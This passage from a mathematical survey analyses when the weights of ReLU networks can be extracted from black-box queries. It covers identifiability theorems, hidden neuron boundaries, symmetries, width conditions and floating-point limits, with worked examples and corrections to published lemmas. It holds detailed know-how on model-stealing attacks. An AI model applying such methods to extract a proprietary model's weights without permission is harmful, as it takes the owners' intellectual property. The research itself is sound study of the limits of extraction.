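Querying N at this point returns F(h₁, h₂). The problem is now to extract a one-hidden-layer network using non-negative inputs, and Theorem 2 solves it. This is why Definition 1 also applies its conditions to the top two layers on their own.

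The extractor searches the two half-axes. With h₂ = 0, F is 2h₁ + 1 and has no kink. With h₁ = 0, F has a kink at h₂ = 1/2, where the affine function changes from 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 to h₁ + 3h₂. The difference is −h₁ + 2h₂ − 1, and the slope increases, so the recovered neuron is φ(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 1). Subtracting it from F leaves an affine function, and the result is

N = φ(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 1) + 2h₁ + h₂ + 1.

This agrees with N everywhere, but A appears as the affine term rather than as a neuron, because A never switches. The extractor has recovered the function and the first layer, but only one of the two neurons in the second layer.

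The algorithm in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* would instead measure how much a second-layer boundary bends at each first-layer hyperplane. Its theorem requires the boundaries of connected neurons to intersect, but B's boundary never meets the hyperplane where h₂ becomes active, because B switches where 2h₂ = h₁ + 1 and h₂ is therefore at least 1/2 everywhere on that boundary. An extractor who can set h₁ and h₂ freely does not need the boundaries to intersect.

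### When the first layer is not surjective

Every stage of the extraction uses surjectivity. It makes the first-layer hyperplanes visible, supports the layer test and the sign test, and lets the extractor choose h. For random weights, the condition reduces to the width limit d₁ ≤ d, since Daniely and Granot show in Lemma 3 that a random W within this limit is surjective with probability one.

Without it, even unlimited queries may not determine the second layer. Suppose the network has a single input x and two first-layer neurons, h₁ = φ(x) and h₂ = φ(−x − 1). One is active for x > 0 and the other for x < −1, so they are never active together. It follows that

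φ(h₁ + h₂ − 1) = φ(h₁ − 1) + φ(h₂ − 1)

for every x. If h₂ is zero, both sides equal φ(h₁ − 1), and if h₁ is zero, both equal φ(h₂ − 1). The left side has one second-layer neuron and the right side has two. They would differ at h = (1, 1), where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, but no input produces these values.

The same gap stops the fourth stage. On the half-axis of h₁, the extractor can find the kink at h₁ = 1. But it cannot measure how the second-layer neuron responds to h₂, because it cannot raise h₂ slightly while keeping h₁ near 1. Even the depth is uncertain in this example, because both sides also equal φ(x − 1) + φ(−x − 2), a network with one hidden layer.

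General position does not exclude the ambiguity. Small changes to the first-layer weights and biases still leave the two neurons never active together, and

φ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c) = φ(v₁h₁ + c) + φ(v₂h₂ + c)

then holds for any v₁ and v₂ as long as c is not positive. The affected networks therefore fill a set of positive volume.

With two inputs, two neurons can avoid each other only if their weight vectors point in exactly opposite directions, but for three neurons no exact relation is necessary. For example, φ(x − 1), φ(y − 1) and φ(1 − x − y) are never all active, since x > 1 and y > 1 imply x + y > 2, and slight changes to the weights do not alter this. If these neurons are h₁, h₂ and h₃, then

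φ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1) = φ(h₁ + h₂ − 1) + φ(h₁ + h₃ − 1) + φ(h₂ + h₃ − 1) − φ(h₁ − 1) − φ(h₂ − 1) − φ(h₃ − 1).

At (3, 2), where h = (2, 1, 0), the left side is 2 and the right side is 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. The single second-layer neuron on the left computes the same function as the six on the right.

A first layer wider than the input does not always cause such an ambiguity. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable weights. The condition d₁ ≤ d is therefore necessary for Daniely and Granot's method but not for uniqueness. The paper also constructs an open set of networks that have no removable neurons but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. So choosing the smallest network does not always determine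 the weights.

### One first-layer state per hyperplane

The layer test relies on the fact that a second-layer boundary leaves its hyperplane P when it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. If the boundary had the same hyperplane P in two first-layer states, it could continue straight across, and the test point on the other side would still be critical.

Surjectivity and non-zero weights already prevent a single second-layer neuron's boundary from lying on the same hyperplane in two different activation states. When the set S of first-layer neurons is active, the boundary's normal is the sum of v_i w_i over i in S. Since the rows w_i are independent and the weights v_i are non-zero, two different sets never give parallel normals. The 2021 version of the paper accordingly lists non-zero second-layer weights as a separate assumption. Two second-layer neurons can still share a hyperplane, but only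 if their weights and biases satisfy an exact relation.

Zero weights violate the condition, but some do not affect the test. If a second-layer neuron has nonzero weights on only two of three first-layer neurons, it does not bend at the third neuron's hyperplane. It still bends at the other two hyperplanes, and the test detects these bends because Algorithm 7 compares P with every candidate.

The test fails if the second-layer neuron takes input from only one first-layer neuron. Suppose we change B in the worked example to φ(2h₂ − 1). Its kink on the x-axis is still at −1.5, but its boundary is now the entire line x − y = −1.5. The extractor now finds a change of slope at (0.5, 2), where it previously found none, so it keeps all three lines as first-layer hyperplanes. Three rows in the plane cannot be linearly independent, so the third stage has no direction that changes only one neuron.

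No better test could determine the layer from the output, because

φ(2φ(x − y + 2) − 1) = φ(2x − 2y + 3).

If x − y + 2 is positive, the inner φ has no effect, and if it is negative, both sides are zero. The right side could be the output of a first-layer neuron that a second-layer neuron passes on unchanged. An extractor could detect that two of the recovered lines are parallel and try to attribute one of them to a second-layer neuron, which would restore a surjective first layer. But the two candidate networks compute the same function, so the extractor would be choosing between them without learning which one the owner has stored.

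### How wide the second layer must be

The partial derivative of F with respect to h_i is the sum of u_k v_ki over the active second-layer neurons. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, this sum is zero only when it has no terms, so the condition on the partial derivatives fails only if all second-layer neurons are inactive at the same h.

Daniely and Granot bound the probability that this happens. The map from h to the d₂ second-layer inputs has an image of dimension at most d₁. Such an image can reach only a limited number of the 2^(d₂) possible combinations of signs, at most (e·d₂/d₁)^(d₁+1) by their estimate. If the weights and bias of each neuron are as likely as their negatives, every combination has the same chance of being reached. The probability that the image includes a point with all inputs negative is then at most

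(e·d₂/d₁)^(d₁+1) / 2^(d₂).

For d₂ = 3.5d₁ this equals 3.5e·(3.5e/2^3.5)^(d₁), or about 9.51 · 0.841^(d₁). It tends to zero as the layers grow, so they give d₂ ≥ 3.5d₁ as a sufficient width. But the bound is useless for small layers because it exceeds 1 until d₁ reaches 14, where it is 0.84. It falls to about 0.0016 at d₁ = 50. The 2021 version claims that a ratio of 3 is enough, but the bound does not support this. At that ratio the bound grows with d₁, because 3e is about 8.15 and 2³ is 8.

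The actual probability is much smaller, and an exact calculation is possible if all the weights and biases have independent random signs. The boundaries of the d₂ neurons and the d₁ hyperplanes h_i = 0 divide the space of all h, including negative values, into

C(d₁ + d₂, 0) + C(d₁ + d₂, 1) + … + C(d₁ + d₂, d₁)

cells, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Each cell corresponds to a different combination of d₁ + d₂ signs. By symmetry, the combination with every h_i positive and every neuron inactive occurs with probability equal to this number divided by 2^(d₁+d₂). That is also the probability of at most d₁ heads in d₁ + d₂ tosses of a fair coin. With one neuron in each layer it gives 3/4, which is correct because φ(vh + c) is active for all positive h only if v and c are both positive.

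| First layer | Second layer | Daniely and Granot's bound | Exact probability that the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | above 1 | 0.00012 |
| 14 | 49 | 0.84 | 0.000006 |
| 50 | 175 | 0.0016 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50 | 100 | above 1 | 0.00003 |
| 16 | 16 | above 1 | 0.57 |
| 128 | 64 | does not apply | 0.999999 |

A ratio of 3.5 is thus more than enough for random weights, and at 50 neurons even a ratio of 2 almost always works. The condition fails slightly more often than not when both layers have the same width, and almost certainly when the second layer is half as wide as the first and the layers are reasonably large. Daniely and Granot's bound does not apply in that last case, because their estimate of the number of sign combinations can be too low when the second layer is narrower than the first.

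Many classifiers narrow from layer to layer as they reduce an image to a few class scores. Others keep a constant width. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), for example, tests networks with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Its attack receives only the predicted labels, and its reconstructions agree with the original networks on more than 98 per cent of labels. Extraction can therefore work without a widening second layer, although agreeing on labels is a much weaker result than producing equal outputs on every input. Trained weights do not have independent random signs either, so neither the bound nor the exact probability applies directly to these networks.

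The condition is also stricter than extraction requires, because it covers every possible h, while the extractor queries only some of them. Its failure can still cause an error if all partial derivatives vanish around a test point on a first-layer hyperplane. The point is then not critical, and Algorithm 7 wrongly assigns the hyperplane to the second layer.

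## Neurons that later layers hide

A first-layer neuron affects the output only through the layers after it. If every later neuron that receives its signal is inactive along its hyperplane, the hyperplane causes no kink in the output and is called a hidden neuron boundary. Queries may then not determine the neuron's bias. Networks with this ambiguity occupy positive volume in the space of weights, unlike networks with shared hyperplanes or other exact coincidences, which occupy none.

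### A boundary without a kink

Take two affine functions of the input, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the network

f = φ(φ(ℓ₁) − φ(ℓ₂) − 1).

Where ℓ₁ = 0, the outer neuron's input is −φ(ℓ₂) − 1, which is at most −1. The outer neuron is therefore inactive on and near this hyperplane, so f is zero immediately on both sides.

The boundary can move without changing f. For any number t above −1, let

f_t = φ(φ(ℓ₁ + t) − φ(ℓ₂) − 1 − t).

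There are two cases:

- If ℓ₁ > −t, the inner φ passes on ℓ₁ + t unchanged. The two t's cancel, and f_t = φ(ℓ₁ − φ(ℓ₂) − 1).
- If ℓ₁ ≤ −t, the first neuron is inactive and the outer neuron's input is −φ(ℓ₂) − 1 − t. This is negative, so f_t = 0. The expression φ(ℓ₁ − φ(ℓ₂) − 1) is also zero here, because ℓ₁ ≤ −t < 1.

So f_t equals φ(ℓ₁ − φ(ℓ₂) − 1) everywhere, whatever the value of t, and f is the case t = 0. With ℓ₁ = x and ℓ₂ = y, the first neuron's boundary is x = 0 for t = 0 and x = −5 for t = 5, but the outputs agree:

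| Input (x, y) | f | f_t for t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | φ(3 − 1 − 1) = 1 | φ(8 − 1 − 6) = 1 |
| (3, −2) | φ(3 − 0 − 1) = 2 | φ(8 − 0 − 6) = 2 |
| (−2, 1) | φ(0 − 1 − 1) = 0 | φ(3 − 1 − 6) = 0 |
| (−9, −9) | φ(0 − 0 − 1) = 0 | φ(0 − 0 − 6) = 0 |

Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one version into the other, because neither operation moves a hyperplane. The formula fails when t < −1. For t = −2, for example, f_t is 1 at the origin instead of 0.

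An extractor could still achieve functional recovery by returning any f_t, but the method for two hidden layers does not find one. The critical points of f form three rays that start at (1, 0): one down the line x = 1, one to the right along y = 0, and one up the line x − y = 1. None of the three lines consists entirely of critical points, so the layer test assigns them all to the second layer and finds no first-layer neuron. Daniely and Granot exclude f through their condition on partial derivatives, which fails near φ(ℓ₁) = φ(ℓ₂) = 0.

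### Why perturbing the weights does not help

Let the outer neuron be φ(v₁φ(ℓ₁) + v₂φ(ℓ₂) + c). The argument above holds whenever v₁ > 0, v₂ ≤ 0 and c < 0. Under these conditions, replacing ℓ₁ by ℓ₁ + t and c by c − v₁t leaves the function unchanged for every t above c/v₁. In f, the values of v₁, v₂ and c are 1, −1 and −1, so the boundary stays hidden even if every weight and bias in the network changes, as long as each changes by less than 1.

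Daniely and Granot remove a different kind of failure by perturbing the weights. They state that adding a random number between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d) to each weight makes a network δ-regular with probability 1 − 2^(−d), for a δ large enough to keep the running time polynomial. This perturbation separates two neurons that share a hyperplane, but it rarely changes the sign of a weight.

The set of networks with a hidden hyperplane has positive volume, but it can still be very small. Suppose the second-layer weights and biases have independent random signs and the first layer is surjective. Apart from exact cancellations, a given first-layer hyperplane is completely hidden only if every second-layer neuron has a negative bias and negative weights on all the other first-layer neurons. This has probability 2^(−d₁d₂), which is 1/4 for the architecture of f and 2^(−100) for a network with ten neurons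 in each layer. With the architecture of f, 3/8 of networks have at least one hidden hyperplane.

One more second-layer neuron can make the boundary visible. In

f + φ(φ(ℓ₁) + φ(ℓ₂) + 1)

the added neuron is always active, so the slope changes at ℓ₁ = 0 and the extractor can locate the hyperplane.

Hiding also requires φ to be exactly flat for negative inputs. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small α instead of replacing them with zero, so it leaves a small change in slope. If all three neurons of f used it, the slope with respect to ℓ₁ would change from α² to α at the boundary that ReLU hides. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) compared the two activation functions in an extraction attack. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons with leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Hidden boundaries may contribute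 to this difference, but the experiment does not isolate their effect. The advantage did not hold for all architectures and layers, and the attack had access to gradients and hidden activations.

### Which boundaries must intersect

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* bases its method of measuring bends on a theorem for fully connected networks of any depth, with two main assumptions:

- The Linear Regions Assumption. The neurons' boundaries divide the input space into regions, and each region must be a maximal connected set on which the network computes one affine function. Two neighbouring regions therefore cannot share a function.
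- The boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect.

Theorem 2 states that, under these assumptions and outside a set of measure zero, the boundaries determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and positive rescaling. Theorem 3 shows that the paper's algorithm can recover them from queries.

"Measure zero" applies only to networks that already satisfy both assumptions. The assumptions fail on a set of positive volume. The network f violates both, because f is the same function on both sides of ℓ₁ = 0 and the outer neuron's boundary lies only where ℓ₁ ≥ 1.

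The boundaries of a neuron z and a neuron z′ in the next layer do not meet if one state of z forces the state of z′. The paper distinguishes four cases, because either state of z can force either state of z′.

If the two neurons are never active together, a small change to the weight between them never affects the output. For example,

φ(1 − φ(x) − φ(−x) + wφ(x − 3))

is the same triangular bump between −1 and 1 for every w ≤ 1. The neuron φ(x − 3) becomes active only where the outer neuron is inactive, and its contribution is too small to activate the outer neuron.

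The other three cases may or may not leave an ambiguity. In f, for example, the outer neuron is inactive wherever the first neuron is inactive, and t is free. Once ℓ₁ is known from the always-active neuron, the slope of f where the outer neuron is active gives the weight between the first and outer neurons, even though their boundaries still do not meet.

Failing to find some intersections does not necessarily prevent the rest of the extraction from succeeding. In experiments on recovering second layers, the paper's algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights but still recovered the rest accurately.

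### Architectures that allow unique weights

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether the function a deep network computes can ever determine its weights. Their Theorem 1 covers fully connected networks with one output, in which no layer is wider than the one before it and every hidden layer has at least two neurons. For each such architecture and each bounded, open, non-empty set of inputs, they construct a network that shares its weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling, with every "general" network of the same architecture that agrees with it on those inputs.

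A general network meets three conditions:

- No neuron's pre-activation has a local maximum or minimum of exactly zero.
- For every choice of active neurons, the products of the weight matrices have the highest possible rank.
- The affine functions that two neurons compute, on any of their linear regions, are not multiples of each other.

Almost all networks are general, so the restriction on the alternatives is mild. But the theorem guarantees only that each architecture it allows has at least one identifiable network. In the abstract, Phuong and Lampert write more broadly that reordering and rescaling are the only weight transformations that preserve the function. This would be false if it were meant to cover every network. Adding a second outer neuron, φ(2φ(ℓ₁) − φ(ℓ₂) − 3), gives f an architecture that the theorem allows, and the shift by t still preserves the function if the new neuron's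 bias changes to −3 − 2t.

Their construction avoids hidden boundaries by using a "transparent" network, in which every input activates at least one neuron in each hidden layer. In a general, transparent network, every point on every neuron's boundary is critical. This serves much the same purpose as Daniely and Granot's condition on partial derivatives.

Phuong and Lampert then assign each boundary to a layer by checking which other boundaries bend where they cross it. A boundary from the last hidden layer may look like a complete hyperplane, but no other boundary can bend where the two cross. If a second boundary bends at the first, a third at the second, and so on for m steps, the first must lie at least m layers below the last hidden layer. In the constructed network, every first-layer hyperplane starts a chain that reaches the last hidden layer, which identifies its layer. The proof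 then removes the first layer and repeats the argument.

They conjectured that the result does not extend to other architectures, but later work found networks with unique weights in many architectures whose layers widen. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) say that a network has no hidden symmetries if every network with the same architecture and function differs from it only by reordering neurons and positive rescaling. Their Theorem 4.1 states that if no layer is narrower than the input, the set of weights without hidden symmetries has positive measure. Elsewhere they require this width only of the hidden layers, and that version applies to networks with several inputs and one output.

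The proof uses second-layer neurons with positive weights and a sufficiently negative bias, so that their boundaries cross every first-layer hyperplane. For example, with ℓ₁ = x and ℓ₂ = y, the boundary of φ(φ(x) + φ(y) − 1) crosses x = 0 at (0, 1) and y = 0 at (1, 0). Changing the plus sign to a minus gives f, whose outer boundary never reaches x = 0. The crossings remain after small changes to the weights, so the construction gives a neighbourhood in which all networks are suitable except a set of measure zero.

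Grigsby and colleagues left some architectures open, such as those whose first hidden layer is wider than the input and whose second is narrower. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* covers these too, as long as the input and every hidden layer have width at least two.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) aims to show that reordering and rescaling are complete in a framework that includes fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Completeness cannot mean that these are the only ambiguities for every choice of weights, because the framework includes fully connected networks such as f. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that earlier work fully described the equivalent solutions when one network learns to imitate another, but warns that the known symmetries may be incomplete in other settings.

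### Checking a particular network

Some networks have identifiable weights, but a particular network may not. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* gives a sufficient condition, called P, for a given network's weights to be identifiable from its outputs on a set Ω of inputs. If P holds, any network of the same architecture that agrees with the given network on Ω has the same weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling. The two networks therefore agree on all other inputs too, so queries from a limited region can be enough.

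The inputs in Ω must be sufficiently varied. *Not all solutions are created equal* points out that changing first-layer weights in a direction orthogonal to all the data does not change the network's outputs on those data. For instance, if a pixel is zero in every permitted image, the output does not depend on that pixel's weights.

Local identifiability is a weaker property that compares a network only with others whose weights are close to its own. Stock and Gribonval gave a necessary and sufficient condition for some finite set of inputs to determine the weights locally, up to rescaling. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) instead starts from a given finite sample and gives numerically testable conditions. The sufficient condition uses the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and biases. For a network with one output, this matrix has a row for each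 sample input and a column for each weight or bias.

In *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define a network's functional dimension as the highest rank this Jacobian reaches on any finite set of inputs where the derivatives exist. Informally, it is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function.

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) formalises rescaling, which leaves one positive factor free for each hidden neuron. The functional dimension is therefore at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons.

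With two inputs, f has ten weights and biases and three hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is at most 7, but it is actually 6. The first neuron is active whenever the outer neuron is, and the output's derivatives with respect to their two biases are both 1 when the outer neuron is active and both 0 when it is inactive. Two columns of the Jacobian are therefore identical for every possible sample, and the missing dimension corresponds to t. The always-active network φ(φ(ℓ₁) + φ(ℓ₂) + 1) has the same architecture and reaches 7 if the hyperplanes of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are different.

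The functional dimension depends on the stored weights, not just on the function. With two inputs, the networks 3φ(ℓ) + 2φ(ℓ) and 5φ(ℓ) + 0·φ(m), where m has a different hyperplane, both compute 5φ(ℓ). The first has functional dimension 3. The second has functional dimension 4 because changing its zero output weight can add a new kink. An extractor who recovers one version therefore cannot infer the functional dimension of the owner's version.

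Full functional dimension does not guarantee unique weights either, because it detects only continuous families. The earlier network

φ(x + 2y − 2) + φ(2x − y + 3) + φ(−3x − y − 1)

has the maximum functional dimension of 9, but reversing all three signs gives another network with the same function.

The following table compares which weights each result covers. None of the results establishes uniqueness for almost all weights when there are two or more hidden layers, and f shows that no such theorem can hold for its architecture.

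| Source | Architecture | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan | one hidden layer | almost all |
| *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* | fully connected, any depth | almost all that meet the two assumptions |
| Phuong and Lampert | non-widening, hidden layers at least 2 wide, one output | one constructed network, compared with general ones |
| Grigsby and colleagues | no layer narrower than the input | a set of positive measure |
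| *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* | input and hidden layers at least 2 wide | an open set |
| *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* | fully connected, at least one hidden layer | any that meet condition P on Ω |
| *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* | deep ReLU networks | any that pass the test, compared only with nearby weights |

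### Hidden symmetries in random networks

Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms that can produce hidden symmetries:

- A neuron in a later layer is inactive for every input and stays so under small changes to its weights.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, as in the triangular bump.
- A later neuron is inactive where an earlier kink would appear, as in f.
- Wherever a neuron is active, the previous layer's outputs lie in a hyperplane.

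In the last case, the neuron's weights can change in a direction that those outputs never reveal. For a single input x, let h₁ = φ(x) and h₂ = φ(x + 1). The neuron

φ((1 + s)h₁ + (1 − s)h₂ − 5 + s)

computes φ(2x − 4) for every s ≤ 5. It is active only for x > 2, where h₂ = h₁ + 1, and there s cancels.

Grigsby and colleagues write that the set of networks with hidden symmetries has positive measure in every architecture with at least one hidden layer. This contradicts Ramakrishnan's result for architectures with exactly one hidden layer, and the mechanisms that Grigsby and colleagues describe require a second hidden layer.

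To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. Every hidden layer had the same width as the input, and the output was a single neuron. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and the biases from one with variance 0.01. For each network, they computed the rank of the Jacobian on random inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the maximum functional dimension. With three hidden layers of width 5, the maximum is 80, so they used 8,000 inputs.

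| Hidden layers | Full dimension at width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These percentages only approximate the shares of networks with unique weights. A finite sample can underestimate the functional dimension because some weights matter only in regions that the sample misses, and the rank does not detect isolated alternative weight settings, such as those with reversed signs. The sampling error is probably modest, since in a test with three hidden layers of width 5 the share had almost stopped changing at the sample size used.

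Grigsby and colleagues suggest that greater depth makes neurons' activity more variable, which makes inactive neurons and collapsed regions more likely. Greater width and input dimension together make boundaries more likely to intersect. Permanently inactive neurons also become rarer as width grows. A second-layer neuron in these networks is inactive for every input only if all its weights and its bias are negative. About 7.6 per cent of networks have at least one such neuron at width 5, compared with about 0.02 per cent at width 15.

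Many networks had a functional dimension below the maximum by roughly a multiple of the width. Grigsby and colleagues argue that permanently inactive neurons do not explain this pattern, because each should reduce the functional dimension by twice the width. That count is right for the earlier hidden layers, but a neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight. If it is permanently inactive, it reduces the functional dimension by the width plus one, which is close to the spacing they observed.

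In a second experiment, the input dimension stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers grew wider. The share of networks with full functional dimension fell slightly instead of rising. The fourth mechanism may contribute, because with five inputs, a hidden layer's outputs can vary in at most five independent directions within any one linear region, however many neurons the layer has.

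## How small δ can be

Almost every network with one hidden layer is δ-regular for some positive δ, but that δ may be extremely small. A small δ hardly matters in exact arithmetic, because the number of queries in Theorem 1 grows only with log(1/δ). But each query also needs more digits as δ shrinks, which matters a great deal in floating-point arithmetic.

### One binary digit per halving

Each halving of the search interval gives the extractor one more binary digit of a kink's position. If δ is a thousand times smaller, the search needs only about 20 more halvings per kink. But the midpoints also have about 20 more binary digits, and the black box has to compute with all of them.

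Slope measurements need even more digits. The search in Daniely and Granot's Algorithm 1 starts at −1/δ and measures the slope there from two inputs δ² apart. These inputs differ by a fraction δ³ of their size, so the extractor needs about 3·log₂(1/δ) binary digits to tell them apart.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the search starts at −1,000,000, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Adding a step of 10⁻¹² leaves the input unchanged, so the extractor queries the same point twice and measures a slope of zero for any network. By this arithmetic, the algorithm as printed fails at δ = 10⁻⁶, even though it would need only 41 halvings per kink.

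### The perturbation lemma

How small δ might have to be is the subject of Lemma 2 in Daniely and Granot. Take any network with one hidden layer of q neurons, d inputs, and weights and biases of at most M in absolute value. Add to each weight and bias an independent random number, uniform between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d). With probability at least 1 − 2^(−d), the new network is δ-regular for

δ = 1 / (10(M + 1)² · q² · d^1.5 · 2^(2d)).

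The proof bounds the probability of violating each condition and adds up the bounds. The main tool is an anti-concentration inequality, which limits how likely a random number is to land in a short interval. If s is uniform between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d), then for any fixed number a

P(|a + s| ≤ α) ≤ 2^d · α.

This holds because s would have to fall in an interval of length 2α, and its density is 2^(d−1).

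The condition that every kink on an axis be δ-non-degenerate shows how the inequality works. Suppose neuron k has a kink at position t on the i-th axis. Its distance from the hyperplane of another neuron j is

|t·w_ji + b_j + s| / ‖w_j‖,

where w_j already includes its noise and s is the noise on the bias b_j. Once all the other random numbers are fixed, t·w_ji + b_j is a fixed number a. The length ‖w_j‖ is at most √d·(M + 1), so the distance can be below δ only if |a + s| is below δ√d·(M + 1). By the inequality, this has probability at most 2^d·δ√d·(M + 1). There are at most d·q² combinations of an axis and two neurons, so the probability that any of them fails is at most

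d^1.5 · q² · δ(M + 1) · 2^d.

The bound printed in item 4 of Lemma 6 is half as large, and its proof contains a sign error. The proof starts from the claim that |a + s| is at least |s| with probability at least 1/2, and concludes that |a + s| is at least α with probability at least 1/2 − α·2^(d−1). The probability of failure is then at most 1/2 + α·2^(d−1), which is useless when summed over many neurons. The next line of the proof gets the sign of the 1/2 wrong and has α·2^(d−1) − 1/2.

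Items 3 and 6 also need larger bounds. Item 3 uses a bound of 3δ for the share of an axis that lies too close to the search grid, but that share can reach 8δ. Item 6 compares a weight with δ without first dividing the weight by the length of the weight vector. With all three corrections, the bounds still add up to less than the factor of 10 in the formula allows, at least for networks with two or more inputs, so the lemma's value of δ remains valid.

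### A network with 784 inputs

For d = 784, q = 100 and M = 1, the formula gives δ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁸², so log₂(1/δ) is about 1,601. The other figures for this case also follow from the formulas.

| Quantity | Needed for this δ | Available in 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the search, 1/δ | 2^1601 | largest number just under 2^1024 |
| The margin δ itself | 2^(−1601) | smallest positive number 2^(−1074) |
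| Significant bits in a query | about 4,800 | 53 |
| Halvings per kink | about 3,200 | (no limit) |

The number of halvings is manageable. Finding all 100 kinks takes about 640,000 queries, in addition to the 157,000 for measuring the hyperplanes, and Carlini and colleagues used about 3 million to extract a trained network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons. The larger obstacle is 64-bit arithmetic, in which the search cannot begin because the end of its starting interval is too large to represent and δ rounds to zero.

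Arbitrary-precision arithmetic would let the extractor write down such inputs, but this would help only if the black box also computed with thousands of digits and returned them all.

Most of the 1,601 bits come from the factor 2^(2d). One factor of 2^d reflects how narrow the noise is, and the other the demand that the failure probability be at most 2^(−d). With noise between −r and r and a permitted failure probability p, the same argument gives

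δ = r·p / (10(M + 1)² · q² · d^1.5).

For r = p = 0.01, δ is about 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴⁸². The noise is now large enough to change the network's outputs noticeably, but Algorithm 3's step length, δ²/4, is still only about 3·10⁻²⁹.

The exponentially small δ does not weaken the theorem. Since log₂(1/δ) is roughly 2d plus a term that grows with log(qM), finding the kinks takes the same order of queries as measuring the hyperplanes, unless q or M is enormous.

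### Perturbed weights and the weights a network has

Lemma 2 shows that, around any setting of the weights, at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the settings within the range of the noise are not δ-regular. The original setting may itself not be δ-regular. An extractor cannot add noise to weights on someone else's server, so the lemma guarantees success only if the owner has added it.

For 784 inputs, even the network's owner could not add the perturbation in 64-bit arithmetic. A weight of 0.5 plus a number below 2^(−784) rounds back to 0.5, so two neurons with the same hyperplane would normally still have the same one after the perturbation. A weight of exactly zero would change, because floating-point numbers are much denser near zero. But if the neuron's bias is 1, its hyperplane would then cross the corresponding axis at a distance of at least 2^784.

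To estimate the typical δ for weights drawn at random over a wide range, suppose all the weights and biases of the network with 784 inputs and 100 neurons are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A weight vector then has a length of about 16, and the same distance formula gives a probability of about 12δ that a given kink lies within δ of a given other hyperplane. Definition 1 covers all 784 axes, so there are about 7.8 million pairs of a kink and another neuron's hyperplane. At δ = 10⁻⁸, about one of these pairs is within δ on average, which violates the definition.

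Algorithm 6 searches only the first axis, which has 9,900 combinations. On that axis, the expected number of failures reaches one at δ ≈ 8·10⁻⁶. The network's practical margin is therefore about 800 times larger than the one in the definition, and both are far larger than 10⁻⁴⁸². But this estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which trained weights may not follow.

### How short steps amplify rounding errors

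A network that returns rounded outputs also limits δ. If each output is off by at most η, the difference between two outputs is off by at most 2η. With a step of δ²/4, as in Algorithm 3, the slope is therefore off by up to

2η / (δ²/4) = 8η/δ².

For η = 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of a 64-bit number near 1, this is 8·10⁻⁸ at δ = 10⁻⁴, but 8 at δ = 10⁻⁸, where the error can be larger than the slope. The typical random network above has a margin of about 10⁻⁸ under Definition 1, so Algorithm 3 could not use that margin as its parameter in 64-bit arithmetic.

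The table below, also derived from the formula, gives the smallest δ that keeps the error in a slope below 0.01 if rounding the output is the only source of error. Real networks also round at every intermediate step.

| Format | Significant bits | Rounding error just above 1 | Smallest usable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3·10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit | 24 | 6·10⁻⁸ | 0.007 |
| 16-bit | 11 | 0.0005 | 0.6 |

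No network with a kink on an axis can be δ-regular for δ = 0.6, because above δ = 1/4 the forbidden bands around the grid points cover the whole axis.

The 0.01-regular network φ(x + 2y − 2) − φ(2x − y + 2) shows the effect with numbers that can be checked by hand. Algorithm 3 measures the affine function to the right of the kink at (2, 0) by taking steps of 0.000025 from the point (2.005, 0). Suppose the network returns outputs to four decimal places.

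| Input | Exact output | Returned output |
|---|---|---|
| (2.005, 0) | −6.005 | −6.0050 |
| (2.005025, 0) | −6.005025 | −6.0050 |
| (2.005, 0.000025) | −6.004925 | −6.0049 |

The extractor computes slopes of 0 and 4, but the true slopes are −1 and 3. Longer steps in the same cell avoid the error. At (3, 0), (3.5, 0) and (3, 0.5), the outputs are −7, −7.5 and −5.5, which give the true slopes exactly.

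Algorithm 3 uses short steps because its guarantee has to cover the worst arrangement of hyperplanes that δ permits. Most networks have much larger cells than this worst case, but an extractor who takes longer steps must determine from rounded outputs whether a step crosses another hyperplane.

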